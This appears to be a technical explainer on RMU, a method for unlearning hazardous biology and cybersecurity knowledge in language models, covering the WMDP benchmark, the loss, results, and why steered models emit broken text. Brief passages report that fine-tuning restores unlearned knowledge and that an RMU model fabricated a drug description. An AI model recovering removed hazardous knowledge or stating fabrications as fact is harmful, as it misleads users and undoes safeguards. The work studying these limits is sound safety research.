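# Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU): steering one transformer layer and why the text then breaks down

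## Unlearning and the parts of a transformer that RMU changes

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) is a fine-tuning method for making a language model forget a body of knowledge, such as how to make a virus more virulent, while preserving its other abilities. Li, Pan and colleagues introduced it in a later revision of *The WMDP Benchmark*, a paper first released in March 2024 that also presents a test of hazardous knowledge. RMU's training objective applies to the vectors inside the model at a single layer partway through, whereas most fine-tuning trains a model on the text it produces. RMU trains the model to move these vectors toward one fixed target when it processes text on the unwanted topics, and to keep them unchanged for all other text.

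The method has a conspicuous side effect. On the targeted topics an RMU model tends to write repetitive or meaningless text. Li and colleagues print an example from Yi-34B, an open model with 34 billion parameters. They asked the unlearned model about influenza and added a suffix that an attack algorithm had optimised for 2,500 steps to extract an answer. The completion opens "To make influenza A and More and more More" and carries on in the same vein. (The suffix is itself gibberish, so the example conveys the flavour of the text better than its cause.)

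### What unlearning aims at

Machine unlearning began as a privacy problem. European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased, but deleting the data doesn't change a model that has already been trained on it. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang and sets out the usual formulation. A learning algorithm A, run on a dataset D, produces a model A(D). The examples to be removed form the forget set S, and the rest of D is the retain set. The ideal outcome is A(D∖S), a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone and therefore not influenced by anything in S.

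This ideal is impractical for large language models. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) calls retraining computationally intractable, and a developer would have to repeat it for every new forget set. Practical methods therefore adjust the weights of the finished model, usually with a loss that has one term to remove the knowledge in the forget set and another to preserve the model's other capabilities using the retain set. The retain set is normally a substitute, because the complete one is often unavailable for reasons of storage, privacy or access. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses harmless texts close to the forbidden topic plus general material such as WikiText, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, while Li and colleagues use WikiText alone.

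The privacy formulation fits hazardous knowledge badly because such knowledge is a topic, not a list of records. In an example from Triantafillou and colleagues, a training set contains many circles, and the forget set contains two of them. A model retrained without those two still recognises circles, including the two it wasn't trained on, because it generalises from the others. They call removing the influence of listed examples "untraining". They reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole concept that the examples represent, for which the reference model is one never trained on any instance of that concept. They classify the work of Li and colleagues as unlearning, and add that the forget texts may never have been in a pretrained model's training data.

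The reference model is fluent under either definition. A model trained without virology papers would still write grammatical English, but its answers about virology would be guesses, vague or wrong. So broken text is not evidence that unlearning has succeeded, and it needs a separate explanation. *Position* (2026), a paper against loose use of the term "machine unlearning", counts an intervention that changes a model's outputs as unlearning only if the result is close to indistinguishable from the retrained model. Li and colleagues write that, because training changes only three layers, RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

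### From tokens to logits

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. A hidden state is the model's vector for one token at one layer. The evidence on RMU is largely about hidden states.

Layers do not replace the vector they receive. They add to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this running sum as the residual stream. If x is the hidden state that enters a layer, the layer makes two additions, the first from its attention block and the second from its multilayer perceptron, or MLP:

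x_mid = x + Attention(hidden states at this position and all earlier ones)

x_out = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The hidden state after layer 20 is thus the token's initial vector plus everything that twenty layers have added. This matters a good deal for RMU because a very long vector added early stays in the sum unless a later layer happens to add its opposite.

Attention is the only route between positions. The MLP works on each position separately, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out, whereas attention takes in the current position and all earlier ones. Each attention block consists of several heads that run side by side. To compute a head's output at position i, the model multiplies the normalised hidden state at every position j up to i by a matrix, which gives a value vector v_j. It also scores how well each position j matches position i, and a function called softmax turns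 the scores into positive weights a_ij that sum to one. The output is

a_i1·v_1 + a_i2·v_2 + … + a_ii·v_i

which *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) describes as a weighted sum of value vectors. Because the weights sum to one, it is a weighted average. A further matrix maps that average back into the residual stream. The weights settle how much each position contributes, and the value vectors settle what it contributes.

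Ferrando and colleagues describe the MLP as having two matrices. The first maps the hidden state to a longer list of numbers, and a non-linear function turns each number into a neuron's activation. The second, the output matrix, maps the activations back to the width of the residual stream. This last step is a plain matrix product, so the MLP's contribution is the sum of the output matrix's rows, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. If training changes only the output matrix of one MLP, the neurons in that MLP have the same activations for a given input as before, but they add different vectors to the stream. Li and colleagues train only MLP weights in RMU, reasoning that MLPs encode the model's knowledge.

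Hidden states can grow long, so modern transformers normalise the vector before each attention block and each MLP. There are two common ways of doing it. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries. (Both then multiply each entry by a learned number, and LayerNorm usually adds another; the example below ignores this.) A vector of four entries is enough to see how they differ:

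| Hidden state | After LayerNorm | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3, 6) | (−1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60) | (0.28, 0.57, 0.85, 1.70) |
| (10, 20, 30, 60), ten times as long | same as above | same as above |
| (11, 12, 13, 16), ten added to every entry | same as above | (0.84, 0.91, 0.99, 1.22) |

LayerNorm and RMSNorm both discard the length of the vector. LayerNorm also removes a constant shift in every entry, but RMSNorm doesn't, and in this example the shift obscures most of the differences between the entries. RMSNorm is now widely used, according to *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026), and Ferrando and colleagues give Llama 2 as an example. With either method, the attention block or MLP receives a normalised copy of the vector, while the sum in the residual stream keeps its full length.

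After the last layer, and usually one more normalisation, the model multiplies the final hidden state by the unembedding matrix. This gives one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. To write text, a program picks a token, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit, so its output is repeatable. It also loops easily, because it picks the same token again if the final hidden state barely changes from one position to the next.

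### How success is scored

Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, WMDP, to measure what unlearning removes. It has 3,668 four-choice questions, of which 1,273 concern biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. The questions deliberately cover the precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous material rather than the material itself, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Random guessing earns 25%, so a successful method should lower the score to about that level. To check what the model keeps, researchers mostly use MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which has 14,079 test questions across 57 subjects. Unlearning should leave the MMLU score unchanged.

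Li and colleagues score both tests the same way. The prompt gives a question, four options marked A to D, and the word "Answer:". The model runs once, and the evaluation program compares the logits of the four letters at the final position, taking the highest as the model's answer. It ignores the tens of thousands of other logits. Suppose the logit for A is 2.1, those for B, C and D are a little lower, and the logit for a comma is 15. The program records A, although the model would have produced a comma under greedy decoding. A multiple-choice score therefore doesn't show whether the model can write a sentence.

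A WMDP score near 25%, which is chance, also does not prove that a model has lost the knowledge, because it could instead have lost the separate ability to connect an answer with its letter. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) found that the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model beat chance on MMLU only when scored on the text of the correct answer instead of its letter. The same study tested three model sizes on a task that requires no factual knowledge, only choosing the option that contains a given token. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, beat chance.

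Researchers usually measure fluency with MT-Bench. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues designed it because they thought tests like MMLU missed the quality of open-ended answers (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, 2023). The base model LLaMA-13B was competitive on conventional benchmarks, but when they asked it for three examples of how a central bank's bond purchases affect daily life, it wrote "increasing the money supply" over and over. MT-Bench has 80 multi-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and roleplay. A strong language model marks each answer from 1 to 10, and the final score is the average over all turns (*GATEAU*, 2024). With GPT-4 as judge, the marks agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time.

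Unlearning can affect multiple-choice accuracy and fluency very differently. Besides RMU, Li and colleagues tried three older methods on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model that started at 58.1% on MMLU and 7.33 on MT-Bench. SCRUB lowered MMLU moderately, to 51.2%, but MT-Bench fell to 1.43, close to the lowest possible score. SSD lowered MMLU much further, to 40.7%, but the model still scored 5.48 on MT-Bench. Ranking the two by MMLU would therefore favor SCRUB, even though it left the model hardly able to hold a conversation.

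MT-Bench also has a gap, and it is the more important one for RMU. Its questions are general, and no category is devoted to pathogens or exploits. A model could write well on all 80 questions and still produce incoherent text when a prompt mentions a virus. WMDP covers the targeted topics but doesn't measure writing quality, which MT-Bench measures only on other topics. Since neither benchmark measures the breakdown, evidence about it has to come from text generated on the forget-set topics or from the model's internals.

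### Training on hidden states instead of outputs

The idea of putting the loss on hidden states came from representation engineering, an approach that Zou, Phan and colleagues named and described in *Representation Engineering* (October 2023), five months before the first release of the WMDP paper. The two papers share ten authors. In representation engineering, researchers study and change the pattern of activity across a whole layer rather than single neurons or circuits. One aim was to make models more honest.

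An earlier technique has the same basic structure as RMU. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and fine-tunes small add-on matrices in the attention blocks of another copy. The loss is the distance, at chosen layers, between the hidden state of the model in training and a target built from the frozen one, so it doesn't depend on output tokens. To build the target, the program runs the frozen model on the same text under two opposed instructions and adds a multiple of the difference between the resulting hidden states to the frozen model's ordinary hidden state. Minimising the distance trains the model to behave as if the favourable instruction were always present.

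Li and colleagues kept the older technique's frozen copy and distance loss but changed the target. In the older technique, the target depends on the input and points in a meaningful direction. Their first attempt at unlearning, CUT, appeared in the first release of their paper and still steered toward a meaningful direction. RMU's target, the anchor, is a random direction multiplied by a chosen length, and it is the same for every token of every forget-set text. RMU applies its loss at only one layer, the steered layer, and does not train the later layers, which still process the steered layer's output.

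## The RMU training procedure, step by step

RMU starts with two identical copies of the finished model and trains only one of them. Li and colleagues call the frozen copy M_frozen and the trained copy M_updated, and write M(t) for the hidden state a copy produces for token t at the steered layer. Every term in the training loss measures a distance, either between two of these hidden states or between one of them and the anchor.

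### The anchor and the two losses

The program creates the anchor before the first update and keeps it fixed for the whole run. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each coordinate of the hidden state (4,096 in Zephyr-7B), divides the resulting vector by its length to get the unit vector u, and multiplies u by the anchor length c. Li and colleagues settled on a random direction after concluding that CUT, their earlier method, worked because it made hidden states longer, not because of the direction in which it steered them.

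The draw contains no negative numbers, so the anchor has none either. In Zephyr-7B, with c = 6.5, its coordinates average about 0.09 and none is much above 0.18. "Random direction" is a slightly loose description, because with all coordinates positive, two independent draws point in fairly similar directions. Their cosine is about 0.75, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. The released code draws a separate u for each topic, one for biology and one for cybersecurity, so the two topics' anchors also point in fairly similar directions.

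The forget loss for one text is

L_forget = average over tokens t of ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖²

The double bars denote the length of a vector, so the squared distance is the sum of the squared coordinate differences. Every token counts equally, including commas and words like "the". The loss reaches zero only if every token of every forget text has the anchor as its hidden state, which would make all those tokens identical at that layer. Training would therefore have to remove the existing contents of each hidden state as well as add a long vector to it.

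The retain loss for one text is

L_retain = average over tokens t of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

The retain loss starts at exactly zero because the two copies of the model are still identical, and its gradient is also zero. The forget loss alone therefore determines the first update. After that, the retain loss penalises any changes the updates have made to how the model processes ordinary text.

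The full loss adds the two, with the retain weight α on the second:

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

The text the model writes on the forget topics is a by-product of how the untrained later layers process the steered hidden states. No part of the training procedure refers to that text, so RMU doesn't train the model to produce or avoid commas or blank lines when someone asks about influenza.

### One update

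For each update, the program runs a batch of forget texts through the model in training, with a hook on the steered layer. A hook is a function that saves a layer's output while the model runs. The program compares the saved vectors with the anchor to get the forget loss. It then runs a batch of retain texts through both copies, saves the output of the same layer in each, and takes the distance between the paired vectors. It multiplies this distance by α, adds the forget loss, and adjusts the trainable weights slightly to lower the total. The frozen copy never processes the forget texts, because the forget target doesn't depend on it.

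With two topics the whole procedure looks like this:

```
for each topic k in (biology, cybersecurity):
    r_k = one random number from [0, 1) per coordinate
    u_k = r_k / length(r_k)

for each update, alternating between the topics k:
    H  = layer-ℓ output of the trained model on a forget batch for k
    L_forget = average squared distance from H to c·u_k

    G  = layer-ℓ output of the trained model on a retain batch
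    G0 = layer-ℓ output of the frozen model on the same retain batch
    L_retain = average squared distance from G to G0

    L = L_forget + α·L_retain
    change the trainable weights in layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ to lower L
```

The published descriptions differ on whether to sum or average the squared differences over coordinates. Li and colleagues write squared lengths, which are sums. *LLM Unlearning*, an analysis of why RMU works, calls the forget loss a mean squared error, which would divide that sum by the number of coordinates. The released code computes both loss terms with PyTorch's standard mean-squared-error function, which by default averages over coordinates as well as tokens, so its loss values for Zephyr-7B are 4,096 times smaller than Li and colleagues' formulas give.

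This makes little difference to the trained model. Both loss terms shrink by the same factor, so α balances them as before and the same weights minimise the loss. The gradients shrink too, but the code uses AdamW, an optimiser that largely cancels the factor by scaling each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. The distinction mainly matters when comparing loss values from different papers.

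### An example in three dimensions

Suppose hidden states had three coordinates and the random draw were (0.2, 0.9, 0.5). Its length is √1.10, or about 1.05. Dividing the draw by its length gives u = (0.19, 0.86, 0.48), and multiplying u by c = 6.5 gives the anchor, about (1.24, 5.58, 3.10).

Now take a token from a forget text whose hidden state is (1, −0.5, 0.2). Its squared distance to the anchor is

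(1 − 1.24)² + (−0.5 − 5.58)² + (0.2 − 3.10)² ≈ 45.4

Suppose earlier updates have moved the hidden state of a token in a retain text by 0.01 in each coordinate. The squared distance to the frozen copy is 3 × 0.01² = 0.0003. Multiplying this by α = 1200 gives 0.36, and the total loss for the two tokens is about 45.8.

The retain term is much smaller than the forget term here, but it has the steeper slope, and training follows the slope. The slope of a squared distance is twice the distance, which gives 2 × 6.74, or about 13.5, for the forget token and 2 × 1200 × 0.017, or about 41, for the retain token. Moving the retain state slightly further from its original position would therefore raise the loss about three times as much as moving the forget state the same distance toward the anchor would lower it.

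If the weights could only move both hidden states by the same vector, starting from no drift, the loss would be lowest after a move of 1/1201 of the way to the anchor, which is less than 0.006 here. A change that affects all text alike therefore barely lowers the loss. To reduce the forget loss substantially, training has to change the weights in ways that affect virology papers and have next to no effect on encyclopedia articles.

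### Which weights change

Li and colleagues found it was enough to train the steered layer and the two before it. Later layers get no gradient from this loss because it doesn't depend on their outputs. The earliest layers could be trained too, but leaving them out saves memory, which made it practical to apply RMU to larger models.

The released code trains only the output matrix of the MLP in each of the three layers. In Zephyr-7B, each matrix turns 14,336 neuron activations into a vector with 4,096 coordinates. Together, the three matrices hold about 176 million weights, roughly 2.4% of the model.

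Training can thus redirect what a neuron adds to the residual stream, but not what it responds to. A neuron that is active on virology papers and quiet on encyclopedia articles is cheap to redirect, because the retain loss hardly registers the change. Redirecting a neuron that is active on both is expensive, for the reason the example gives. So the model's ability to treat the two kinds of text differently has to come mostly from distinctions that the original network already made. (Mostly, because the second and third of the trained layers receive the altered output of the first, and their neurons can respond differently as a result.)

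The same three matrices also have to remove the old contents, while the attention blocks in the trained layers keep adding to the stream. For the sum to equal the anchor, the MLPs must supply the anchor minus everything else in the sum, which differs from token to token. Whether training gets that far depends on the particular run and can't be determined from the loss function.

Layer numbers are easy to get wrong by one, because the code counts from zero and the steered layer's number refers to its output. When Li and colleagues steer layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, they train layers 5, 6 and 7 and apply the loss to the vector that leaves layer 7. That vector is also the input to layer 8, so a plot of the vectors entering each layer shows the sudden change at layer 8.

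### The training texts

The biology forget set consists of research papers from PubMed, including those that the question writers used for WMDP-Bio. For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues searched GitHub for passages on offensive techniques. They then had Mixtral-8x7B rate each passage from 0 to 10 for practical attack detail and kept those that scored at least 9. They left the WMDP questions out of training because they wanted a method that would generalise from a limited sample of text to a whole area of knowledge.

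The biology test is still fairly easy for RMU to pass, because its questions come from papers in the forget set. A second test partly addresses this concern by using 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues had removed while building the benchmark because they were too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on these questions was similar to its accuracy on WMDP-Bio, both before and after RMU.

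RMU's developers did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were less sure that the safety benefit would outweigh the damage to general abilities. The WMDP-Chem questions are therefore useful for checking how precisely a method targets what it unlearns.

The program alternates between biology and cybersecurity updates, so a run of 300 updates gives each topic 150. Li and colleagues don't explain the choice, but the loss suggests a reason. Each update uses one topic's forget texts and some general text. If all the biology updates came first, nothing in the cybersecurity phase would keep the hidden states for virology papers near their anchor. Both phases train the same three matrices, so the cybersecurity updates could undo part of the biology training.

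The general text is WikiText. Li and colleagues had already assembled a retain set for each subject, with general biology papers for one and code-related passages on topics such as databases and operating systems for the other. But RMU worked better when the retain texts differed clearly in content from the forget texts. Their explanation is that closely related retain texts cause the model to relearn what it has just unlearned. The form of the loss suggests a similar explanation. A paper on harmless viruses shares most of its vocabulary with a paper on dangerous ones, and many of the same neurons presumably respond to both. With general biology in the retain set, the retain term, weighted by α, would protect the same neurons that the forget loss is meant to redirect.

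WikiText avoids that conflict, but it provides little information about where hazardous biology ends and ordinary biology begins, and RMU models do lose accuracy on neighbouring school subjects. Li and colleagues used the subject-specific sets to look for this kind of spillover in Yi-34B. Hidden states on the forget texts grew sharply longer after about 200 updates, while those on the subject-specific retain texts, which were not used in training, stayed about as long as in the frozen copy. The lengths therefore show little sign of spillover, but this measurement would miss a change in a vector's direction that left its length the same.

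### The published settings

Li and colleagues chose the steered layer by a search that began at the third layer, and tried 150, 300 and 500 updates. They give no learning rate in the paper. For the three models they report these values:

| Model | Steered layer | Trained layers | Anchor length c | Retain weight α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 5, 6, 7 | 6.5 | 1200 |
| Yi-34B | 15 | 13, 14, 15 | 300 | 350 |
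| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 5, 6, 7 | 300 | 1600 |

The steered layer is about a quarter of the way through each model, since Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B have 32 layers and Yi-34B has 60. The anchor lengths look far less consistent. Mixtral's anchor is 46 times as long as Zephyr's, even though the two models' hidden states have the same width.

Comparing α across rows also requires taking c into account. If the original hidden states are short relative to the anchor, the forget loss starts near c², which is about 42 for Zephyr-7B and 90,000 for the other two models. Dividing c² by α gives the squared retain drift at which the weighted retain loss equals the starting forget loss. This is 0.035 for Zephyr-7B, 56 for Mixtral-8x7B and 257 for Yi-34B. The published settings therefore allow hidden states on ordinary text to move much further, in absolute terms, in the two larger models. How much this movement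 matters depends on how long those hidden states normally are, which varies by model and layer.

### Results in 2024

The WMDP benchmark had 4,157 questions when Li and colleagues first announced it. The figures below come from the revised version, so they shouldn't be mixed with numbers from the first release. WMDP and MMLU scores are percentages.

| Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | WMDP-Chem | MMLU | MT-Bench |
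|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| with LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 41.4 | 44.7 | 1.00 |
| with SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 40.4 | 51.2 | 1.43 |
| with SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 33.8 | 40.7 | 5.48 |
| with RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 57.1 | 7.10 |
| Yi-34B, original | 75.3 | 49.7 | 58.6 | 72.6 | 7.65 |
| with RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 55.4 | 70.6 | 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, original | 74.8 | 52.0 | 55.2 | 68.2 | 8.30 |
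| with RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 54.7 | 67.1 | 8.17 |

On all three models, RMU removed between 79% and 89% of the margin over chance on the two targeted tests and lowered MMLU scores by one or two points. Li and colleagues fairly describe the scores for Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B as near random, though they are still slightly above chance. Zephyr-7B's 31.2% on the 1,273 biology questions is more than four standard errors above the 25% expected from guessing.

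Chemistry was not a target, so the chemistry column shows how targeted each method's changes were. RMU left Zephyr-7B's score unchanged and lowered Yi-34B's by 3.2 points. SSD lowered the chemistry score by 12 points, and LLMU and SCRUB lowered it by four or five. Much of the effect of SSD, LLMU and SCRUB on the hazardous topics may therefore have been general damage.

All three baselines work from the model's outputs. LLMU trains the model away from the forget texts and toward random answers. SCRUB pushes the model's output probabilities away from the original model's on forget texts and keeps them close on retain texts. SSD finds weights that matter more for predicting the forget texts than the retain texts, and shrinks them. The comparison is one-sided in some respects, because SCRUB and SSD began as methods for image classifiers and Li and colleagues had to adapt them. They also note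 earlier evidence that SCRUB does badly without most of the relevant training data, which is the situation here. They searched over settings for each baseline, but only on Zephyr-7B, and dropped all three after poor results there.

To test whether RMU had only hidden the answers, Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the correct option from the hidden states. The probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer, so Li and colleagues concluded that RMU does more than superficially mask the knowledge. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because of how RMU is trained. Below the three trained layers, the hidden states are identical to the original model's, so a failed probe there reveals nothing about unlearning. Above them, the probe uses hidden states that RMU is designed to disrupt. Its failure there shows that the answer is hard to extract from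 those states, but can't show that the later layers' weights have lost anything, because RMU never changes those weights.

Further training can bring the scores back. When Li and colleagues applied the first release of their method to Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr-7B was made, and then fine-tuned the result on the cybersecurity forget set, its WMDP-Cyber accuracy recovered. This is a weakness for anyone who publishes a model's weights. The recovery doesn't prove that the knowledge had survived, though, because the fine-tuning texts teach cybersecurity.

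RMU has held up reasonably well against newer methods. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, compared nine of them and judged RMU the best overall at removing the targeted knowledge while preserving the model's usefulness. But they were mainly interested in whether an unlearned model responds that it doesn't know something, and RMU did poorly on that. When they asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its cardiovascular risks, their RMU model generated a made-up description of the drug, while a model trained with NPO, a method that lowers the probability of the original answers, generated repetitive tokens. A single example can't show how often each failure happens, but it shows that an RMU model can also fail by generating fluent but false text.

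## Theory: what the later layers compute once steering has converged

RMU doesn't change any weights after the steered layer. On a forget topic, the later layers therefore apply their original weights to vectors that the original model never produced. Their output can be derived exactly in the limit of converged steering, where the hidden state at every position equals the anchor. The derivation below uses only the formulas for attention, MLPs and normalisation, and doesn't come from a paper on RMU.

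### Every position at the anchor

Suppose the steered layer outputs the same vector, c·u, at every position of the prompt. The next layer normalises identical vectors and gets identical results. Each attention head multiplies these by its value matrix, so the head has the same value vector v at every position. Its output at position i is

a_i1·v + a_i2·v + … + a_ii·v = (a_i1 + a_i2 + … + a_ii)·v = v

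because the weights sum to one. A head could put all its weight on the previous word or spread it over the whole prompt, and the output would be v either way. Attention is the only route between positions, so no position now receives anything about the words at the others.

Word order makes no difference either, because position affects only the attention weights a_ij, which have dropped out of the formula. Zephyr-7B, like most recent open models, encodes position by rotating the vectors it uses to compute attention scores, and it does not rotate the value vectors.

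After attention, every position holds c·u plus the same addition. The MLP then receives the same input at every position and adds the same vector to each. The layer's output is again one vector repeated at every position, though no longer c·u, so by induction the same holds for every later layer. The final logits therefore depend on the anchor and the later layers' weights, but not on the prompt's words, their order or their number.

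Under greedy decoding, such a model writes the token with the highest logit. If that token's hidden state also lands on the anchor, the logits stay the same and the model repeats the token indefinitely. If the highest-logit token is the end-of-text token, the answer is empty. Sampling draws each token independently from the same distribution, so neighbouring words are unrelated.

The model gives the same letter for every question on a multiple-choice test. If that letter is B, its score on the WMDP questions of Li and colleagues is the share of questions whose correct answer is B, which is about 25% if the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters. Biology and cybersecurity have separate anchors, so the letter can differ between the two tests.

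A fully converged model gives every question the same letter, so its score on a given test is the share of questions for which that letter is correct. Only four scores are possible, and because they sum to 100%, at most three can exceed 25%. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) reports scores that can be checked against this limit. It tests a variant of RMU that sets the anchor length from the length of each text's original hidden state, applied to Yi-6B once for each choice of steered layer. Ten of the resulting models had eight different scores on WMDP-Bio, all between 25.4% and 27.8%. At most three of those scores can come from fully converged models, so at least five of the ten models must have given different letters to different questions, even though all ten scored close to chance. This check is not conclusive,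 because the anchor length in this variant differs between texts and could itself change the letter. Still, it suggests that a score near 25% is weak evidence of complete convergence.

### Close to the anchor

Real training runs stop short of the limit, so the hidden state of token t is c·u + d_t, where d_t is whatever still distinguishes that token from the others. Normalisation before each attention block and MLP divides the whole vector by its length, so d_t shrinks along with the anchor c·u.

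If c = 6.5, the published value for Zephyr-7B, and d_t has length 0.5 and is at right angles to u, the hidden state has length √(6.5² + 0.5²), or 6.52. The distinguishing part d_t makes up 0.5/6.52 of that, about 7.7%. Two such hidden states have a cosine of 0.994 if their distinguishing parts are also at right angles to each other. In an ordinary hidden state of length 1, the same d_t would make up half of the length. As long as d_t is short compared with the anchor, its share is roughly |d_t|/c, so an anchor of length 300, as in Yi-34B, gives the same 7.7% if the distinguishing parts have length 23. Any part of d_t that points along u only lengthens or shortens the vector, and normalisation removes nearly all of it.

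Attention suffers more than this share suggests. A head scores how well position j matches position i by multiplying two vectors, a query computed from the state at i and a key computed from the state at j. Near the anchor, each is a constant vector plus a small token-specific part, so the score is a sum of four products:

- constant query × constant key, which varies only with the distance between i and j
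- token-specific query × constant key, which, apart from distance, is the same for every j, so that softmax cancels it
- constant query × token-specific key, which favours certain earlier tokens whatever the current token is
- token-specific query × token-specific key, which matches the current token with particular earlier ones

Attention heads can match a pronoun to the name it refers to only through the last product. It contains two small factors, so it shrinks with the square of the ratio. In the example, it falls from 0.5² = 0.25 to 0.077² = 0.006, a factor of about 42. Heads would then weight earlier tokens mainly by distance, with some preference for particular tokens that is the same at every position.

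Small differences remain, and later layers may amplify them. Even a small difference can reverse the order of two nearly equal logits, so it can still determine which of the four answer letters has the highest logit, even when the model would write none of them. Broken text can therefore appear well before accuracy falls to 25%.

The size of d_t depends on how training moved the hidden state towards the anchor. If the trained MLPs replace the old contents of the hidden state with the anchor, d_t is a small remainder and may contain little of the original information. If they only add a long vector, d_t is close to the entire original hidden state. Replacement gives a lower loss, because all of d_t counts as error, but adding alone also reduces the loss a lot.

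### Tokens that stay unsteered

At least one position can't reach the anchor under the published settings. Most tokenisers put the same marker at the start of every text, and that position can attend only to itself, so its hidden state is identical in forget and retain texts. As the three-dimensional example showed, a retain weight of 1200 then keeps that state almost unchanged.

Fixed wording at the start of a prompt behaves similarly. The usual template for WMDP questions opens with "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about Biology", and MMLU prompts open the same way apart from the subject. Until the subject appears, the model's hidden states are the same for both tests, so steering them for one also steers them for the other.

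These exceptions only partly weaken the derivation. Suppose the opening tokens keep their ordinary states while every later token is at the anchor. Attention then averages two kinds of value vector, so its weights affect the result again. But the opening is the same for every question, and the later positions all compute the same query apart from the rotation for position. By the same induction as before, the final hidden state at each position depends only on that position's index. The logits can therefore change as the text gets longer, which can break up a perfect loop or lead from one repeated token to another. They still carry no information about the question beyond its length, so accuracy stays at chance unless length happens to predict the answer.

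The derivation fails for prompts that are only partly on topic. In a question about storing a vaccine, the hidden states of some tokens might be near the anchor, others halfway and others unmoved. Attention can then draw real content from the unmoved tokens, so the output depends on the prompt again. WMDP questions may behave the same way, because RMU trains on research papers and code passages, not exam questions. After the model generates several dozen blank lines, the early layers may also stop producing the pattern that triggers steering, and the text could recover or turn into something else.

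### Proposition 1: normally distributed logits

Dang and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025, were the first of the two groups discussed here to put converged steering into a formal statement. They assume that the hidden state of every token in a forget text is

c·u + ε

where ε is a small random error drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance η in every coordinate. Let g stand for everything the later layers do, and W for the unembedding matrix. The logits are then W·g(c·u + ε). Since ε is small, Dang and colleagues replace g by its straight-line approximation at the anchor:

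W·g(c·u + ε) ≈ W·g(c·u) + W·J·ε

Here J is the Jacobian, the matrix that gives the change in g's output for a small change in its input. A fixed matrix times a normally distributed vector is again normally distributed, so the logits follow a normal distribution with

mean W·g(c·u) and covariance η·W·J·Jᵀ·Wᵀ

The mean is the constant set of logits from the exact limit, and the covariance describes how far the leftover error spreads the logits around it. g is written as a function of a single vector, although the later layers take in the vectors at every position. The proof handles this by treating the next token as independent of the earlier ones. A more careful version would give each position its own error and add up their contributions. This would change the covariance, but the logits would still be normally distributed with the same mean.

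For a given model and prompt, ε is deterministic. The normal distribution describes how ε varies over tokens and prompts, and it is more a convenient assumption than a finding. What remains in the hidden state after training might well encode the word, its position or the topic. If it does, the proposition treats information that could still support a correct answer as noise.

Dang and colleagues hypothesise that the logits in RMU models are random, and that this randomness signifies low confidence and leads to wrong or nonsensical responses. The proposition doesn't establish low confidence, because confidence depends mostly on the mean logits, which the proposition doesn't specify. For example, two models with a four-token vocabulary can have the same logit covariance, with a random spread of 0.5 in each logit, but different means. If the mean logits are 12, 2, 1 and 0, the model picks the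 first token practically every time, with a probability of about 0.9999. If they are 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7, the top probability is about 0.29 and the choice changes constantly.

The hypothesis also becomes less plausible as convergence improves. As the hidden states approach the anchor, η and the covariance both fall toward zero, so the logits become less random. A perfectly converged model might repeat one token with near certainty. Dang and colleagues also measured lower peak logits in actual RMU models, but the proposition neither predicts nor explains this result.

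Their argument about anchor length has a different problem. They note that the variance of c·u is c² times the variance of u, and suggest that a larger c could therefore make the logits more random. But u never changes during training, so within one model c·u is a constant, and a constant has no variance. The formula describes how anchors differ between training runs with different random draws, whereas the incoherence occurs within a single model. (They also give the coordinates of c·u as uniform between 0 and c, which overlooks the division by the vector's length.)

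For a single model, the normalisation argument suggests the opposite. The error ε changes the normalised copy of c·u + ε by roughly ε/c, so for a given error, a longer anchor (larger c) should make the logits vary less with the prompt. But a larger c may also affect the size of the error, because training has to move the hidden states further. The net effect has to be measured experimentally, as Dang and colleagues partly acknowledge when they call the later layers too nonlinear for a complete analysis.

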